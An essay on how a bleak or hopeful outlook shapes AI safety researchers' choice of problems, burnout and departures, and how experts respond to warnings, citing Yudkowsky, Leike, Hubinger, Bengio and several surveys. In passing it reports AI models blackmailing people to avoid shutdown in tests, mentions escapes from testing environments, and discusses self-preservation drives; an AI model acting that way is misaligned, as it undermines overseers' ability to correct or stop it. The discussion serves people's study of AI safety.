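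Researchers may also choose easier problems for reasons that have less to do with psychology. According to *What just happened?*, the field began turning to pragmatic, empirical work around the time of OpenAI's founding. Young researchers also need publications, and a failed attempt at an enormous problem is hard to publish. In 2011 the economist Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared biologists whose funder tolerated early failure with similarly accomplished biologists on ordinary government grants. The first group produced a larger number of highly cited papers and also more flops. If AI safety works the same way, a researcher could be completely pessimistic and still choose an easy problem because her grant runs out next year.

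### When a bleak outlook favours the hard problem

The outlook might affect which problem a researcher should choose, even if she never deceives herself. Suppose a good outcome requires solving two separate problems. The easier one has a 90 percent chance of being solved and the hard one has a 5 percent chance, so the chance of solving both is 4.5 percent. Raising the easier problem's chance by one percentage point adds 0.05 points to the total, while raising the hard problem's chance by the same amount adds 0.9 points, which is 18 times as much. A researcher who believes these numbers should work on the hard problem unless she could make at least 18 times as much progress on the easier one.

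Suppose instead that she thinks the hard problem has an 80 percent chance of being solved. A point of progress on it is then worth only 1.125 times as much as a point on the easier problem, so she might as well work on whatever she is best at. Her optimism would lead her away from the hard problem, which would be the right choice if that optimism is justified.

But a pessimist may also expect to make less progress on the hard problem. If she thinks nothing she does will raise the 5 percent, she has no reason to work on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky addressed this difficulty in "Death with Dignity", an essay he posted on April 1, 2022. He thought humanity's chance of survival was so close to zero that doubling it would hardly feel worth the trouble. He therefore suggested that people try to help humanity die with more dignity, which he measured by the logarithm of the odds of survival. On that scale,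 going from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 counts for about as much as going from 1 percent to 2 percent. The scale may help people keep working, but it is a poor measure of the work's value, because the second improvement would save a hundred times as many lives on average.

Yudkowsky also described how hope leads researchers astray. A researcher faces an unpleasant possibility, decides that everyone is doomed if it is true, and carries on as if it were false. If she makes five such assumptions, each with a 30 percent chance of being right, there is only about a 1 in 400 chance that the world she is planning for is the real one.

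Yudkowsky's essay affected readers' motivation differently. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* describes his framing as demotivating and depressing. In card games, "outs" are the few cards that could still save a losing player. Another reader said the essay had helped convince them to try to solve alignment. People who comment on such essays aren't typical, but their responses show that the same bleak message can discourage one person and motivate another.

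A change of priorities at Yudkowsky's own institute is evidence against the view that pessimists stick with the hardest technical problem. In early 2024 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, so they set out to persuade governments to stop the AI race, which may be just as hard.

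### An optimist who chose a hard problem

Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI and moved to Anthropic in 2024, published an essay in 2022 on why he was optimistic about OpenAI's approach. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site, he acknowledges the risks but believes that a concerted effort can produce safe AI. One of his reasons for optimism was that he had a more modest goal than controlling a superintelligence directly. He wanted to build an AI that could do alignment research about as well as people can, and then have it work on the harder problem.

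Another of his reasons was that checking an answer is easier than producing one. He told 80,000 Hours, a career advice non-profit, that this was true of many tasks, including alignment research. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to solve and a minute to check. But a sudoku has fixed rules, and a plan for controlling a superintelligence can't be tested on one because none exists yet.

In 2023 Leike and Ilya Sutskever started a team at OpenAI to solve superintelligence alignment by mid-2027. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he particularly wanted to hire machine-learning researchers who hadn't worked much on alignment. Few of them would probably have joined a four-year project whose leader expected it to fail.

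Leike is a counterexample to the claim that optimists avoid the decisive problems. Soares could answer that Leike chose the right problem but planned to bypass it, since an AI good enough at alignment research may already have taken the sharp left turn.

In January 2026, Leike wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic than he had ever been. Anthropic's tests showed practically none of one kind of misbehaviour that had been more common before, which included blackmailing people to avoid being shut down. But he also wrote that developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models produce. He called aligning superhuman models an unsolved problem. His team had spent a good part of 2025 working on how to supervise AI at tasks with no clear right answer, and hadn't made much progress.

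Optimism hadn't stopped Leike from trying something hard or from admitting that it wasn't working. He still hoped that AI could take over most of the research. One reader objected that human scientists catch each other's mistakes because they make different ones, while copies of one model may all miss the same thing. Leike also wrote before that summer's escapes from testing environments.

Evan Hubinger sounds much gloomier than Leike, but they seem to agree on which problem is hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he first wrote for colleagues at Anthropic, Hubinger too describes most current models as pretty well aligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes both men and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, and all three say the serious trouble will come with systems smarter than people.

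### Hope and exhaustion as reasons to leave

Some researchers do leave because they are hopeful. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because there was "no point" in more speculative alignment work. In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* he says he is fairly but not fully convinced that alignment will happen by default, and he invites readers to attack his argument. His case fits the claim about optimism well, but it is avoidance only if he is wrong, and he seems to have become hopeful by looking at how today's models behave.

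David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, changed his estimate even more. In January 2026 he lowered his probability of human extinction from AI from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent. The new estimate is about one-seventh of the old one, but still not negligible.

*You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* describes a safety researcher who was pretty sure that alignment would be solved by default. People kept telling him to carry on for the sake of the remaining 1 percent. The essay argues that someone whose top priority has just become perhaps a hundred times less important should be free to notice this and consider other work. Soares worries about experts who are embarrassed to sound alarmed, but in some circles experts may be just as embarrassed to sound calm, which would make it harder for the field to know what its members think.

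Some evidence also points to exhaustion. In 2026 Spencer Greenberg, who runs the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, told 80,000 Hours about a survey of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes. About 60 to 110 people answered each question. Forty-five percent had considered cutting back or leaving because the work was psychologically difficult, and 52 percent said such difficulties made them at least moderately less effective. Few seemed to have a clinical disorder.

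The bleak subject may account for only part of the strain. The most common complaint was trouble switching off from work (68 percent), followed by feeling like an impostor (60 percent) and burnout (59 percent). Only 29 percent reported hopelessness or depression. In ordinary science, too, 51 percent of postdoctoral researchers in a 2020 survey by the journal *Nature* had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. Long hours, short contracts and competition for jobs could explain much of the strain in both groups.

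Greenberg's survey is also small. People who were struggling may have been more eager to answer it, and those who had already quit were probably less likely to see it. To learn whether pessimism makes people quit, he would have to compare pessimists with optimists in the same jobs and see who was still there a few years later.

A bleak outlook may attract people before it wears them out. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, remembered feeling a kind of high when she first became convinced that existential risks were real, because she had found something important to work on. Greenberg thought this was common because people like having special knowledge about the fate of the world. Therapists had told Rodriguez that the high could give way to a constant, low-grade sense of emergency. If so, judging how well bleak messages work would require counting both the people who join and the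 people who later leave.

### What machine-learning researchers made of the warnings

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory texts and talks to 28 machine-learning researchers, chosen at random from people who had published at three leading conferences. The researchers rated eight of these materials from 1 to 7 on how much they liked them, how much they agreed with them and how informative they found them.

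*More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, did best. Joe Carlsmith's talk on AI systems that seek power came last, just below Ajeya Cotra's essay on why alignment could be hard. Gates and Burns noted that people already worried about AI tended to like both the talk and the essay. The researchers often said they wanted to hear from other AI researchers and see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophy, speculation and an emphasis on fear.

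People can dislike a text that changes their minds, so this result is weaker evidence against frank warnings than it looks. A commenter pointed out that an article with nothing to say about AI risk could have won, and that Steinhardt hardly discusses the risk until the last of his four posts. Gates's own talk came second, and some participants may have been polite about it. Gates and Burns called the study a small pilot, and they didn't check whether anyone changed their views or their work. The findings may also be dated, because the researchers of 2022 had seen far less capable systems than those of 2026.

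In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) came closer to testing whether such texts persuade experts. Field surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning and randomly gave each one of four readings. Three were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that didn't mention extinction. Participants rated nine statements before and after reading.

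Their answers moved slightly towards concern, but the change was too small to rule out chance. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each reading. With groups that small, two readings would have to differ in effect by more than 0.8 standard deviations for a researcher to have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly three times the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found for fear appeals. Asking people the same questions twice makes a study more sensitive, but Field could still easily have missed an effect of ordinary size.

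Field also asked how well respondents knew some ideas from AI safety, including instrumental convergence, the argument that a system with almost any goal has reason to avoid being switched off. Sixty-three percent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly (a correlation of −0.30) or that catastrophic risks are overstated (−0.23).

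Familiarity accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in people's answers (a correlation of −0.30), although Field describes the link between unfamiliarity and lack of concern as strong. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (a correlation of 0.09). Seventy-seven percent thought so, including many who barely knew the terms.

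The correlations also don't show that learning about AI safety makes experts worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about it. About ten of the participants were safety researchers, most of whom Field had found through an AI safety fellowship. When asked to rate their agreement that the risks are overstated on a five-point scale, they averaged 1.57 and the academics averaged 3.27. Safety researchers know the vocabulary from their job, so including them would create some correlation between knowing it and worrying, even if learning it had never worried anyone. About 90 percent of the people Field emailed didn't reply, and they may have been less interested in the subject.

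People can also grasp an idea without knowing its name. About half of the participants expected advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to what instrumental convergence means.

No study found so far has randomly given AI experts a bleak or hopeful outlook and then tracked what they worked on. Fellowships that train new safety researchers would be a good place to run one. Half of the fellows could hear a lecture by Soares and half could hear one by Leike, so both speakers could say what they believe. Scoring the results would be harder, because judges would have to rate how directly each fellow's project dealt with the hardest problem, and a judge who agreed with Soares might fail a project that a judge who agreed with Leike thought was excellent.

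### What people do after admitting there is no solution

Yoshua Bengio changed the direction of his work after he began to face the dangers of AI. In 2025 he launched LawZero with about $30 million from donors. It is developing what he calls Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict things without pursuing goals. He hopes it can also act as a check on AI agents that do pursue goals. Bengio's case supports the view that facing a bleak outlook can redirect an expert's work, and that doing so may attract funding. But Soares might say that Bengio, too, is trying to avoid the hard problem, because he doesn't want to build a system that would need aligning.

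OpenAI was also candid in 2023, when it announced Leike's team. It said that it had no solution for controlling a superintelligent AI, and promised the team 20 percent of the computing power it had secured so far. The admission helped explain why the team needed so much and may have helped to win the promise, but it didn't make OpenAI keep its priorities. Leike resigned in May 2024, saying that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to products. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

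Leike joined Anthropic the same month, so the field kept his work although OpenAI lost it. A resignation's effect on work on the hard problem depends on what the person was doing, what they do next and who replaces them. Suppose a safety researcher leaves a company and gets 40 percent as much done outside, because she no longer has its computers or its newest models. If her replacement gets 90 percent as much done as she did and would otherwise have worked on something unrelated, the total rises to 130 percent of what she used to do. If the company leaves her post empty, the total falls to 40 percent. Even then, she might do more good outside if the company had kept her busy with the faults of its current products and she can now choose the harder problem.

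Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, so his resignation did not directly reduce safety research. It may have slowed Anthropic's progress very slightly until it replaced him. A safety researcher who resigns gives up more, including the chance to argue with the people who decide when to release the next model. Hubinger still has that chance and has used it to tell them there is no plan yet for superintelligence.
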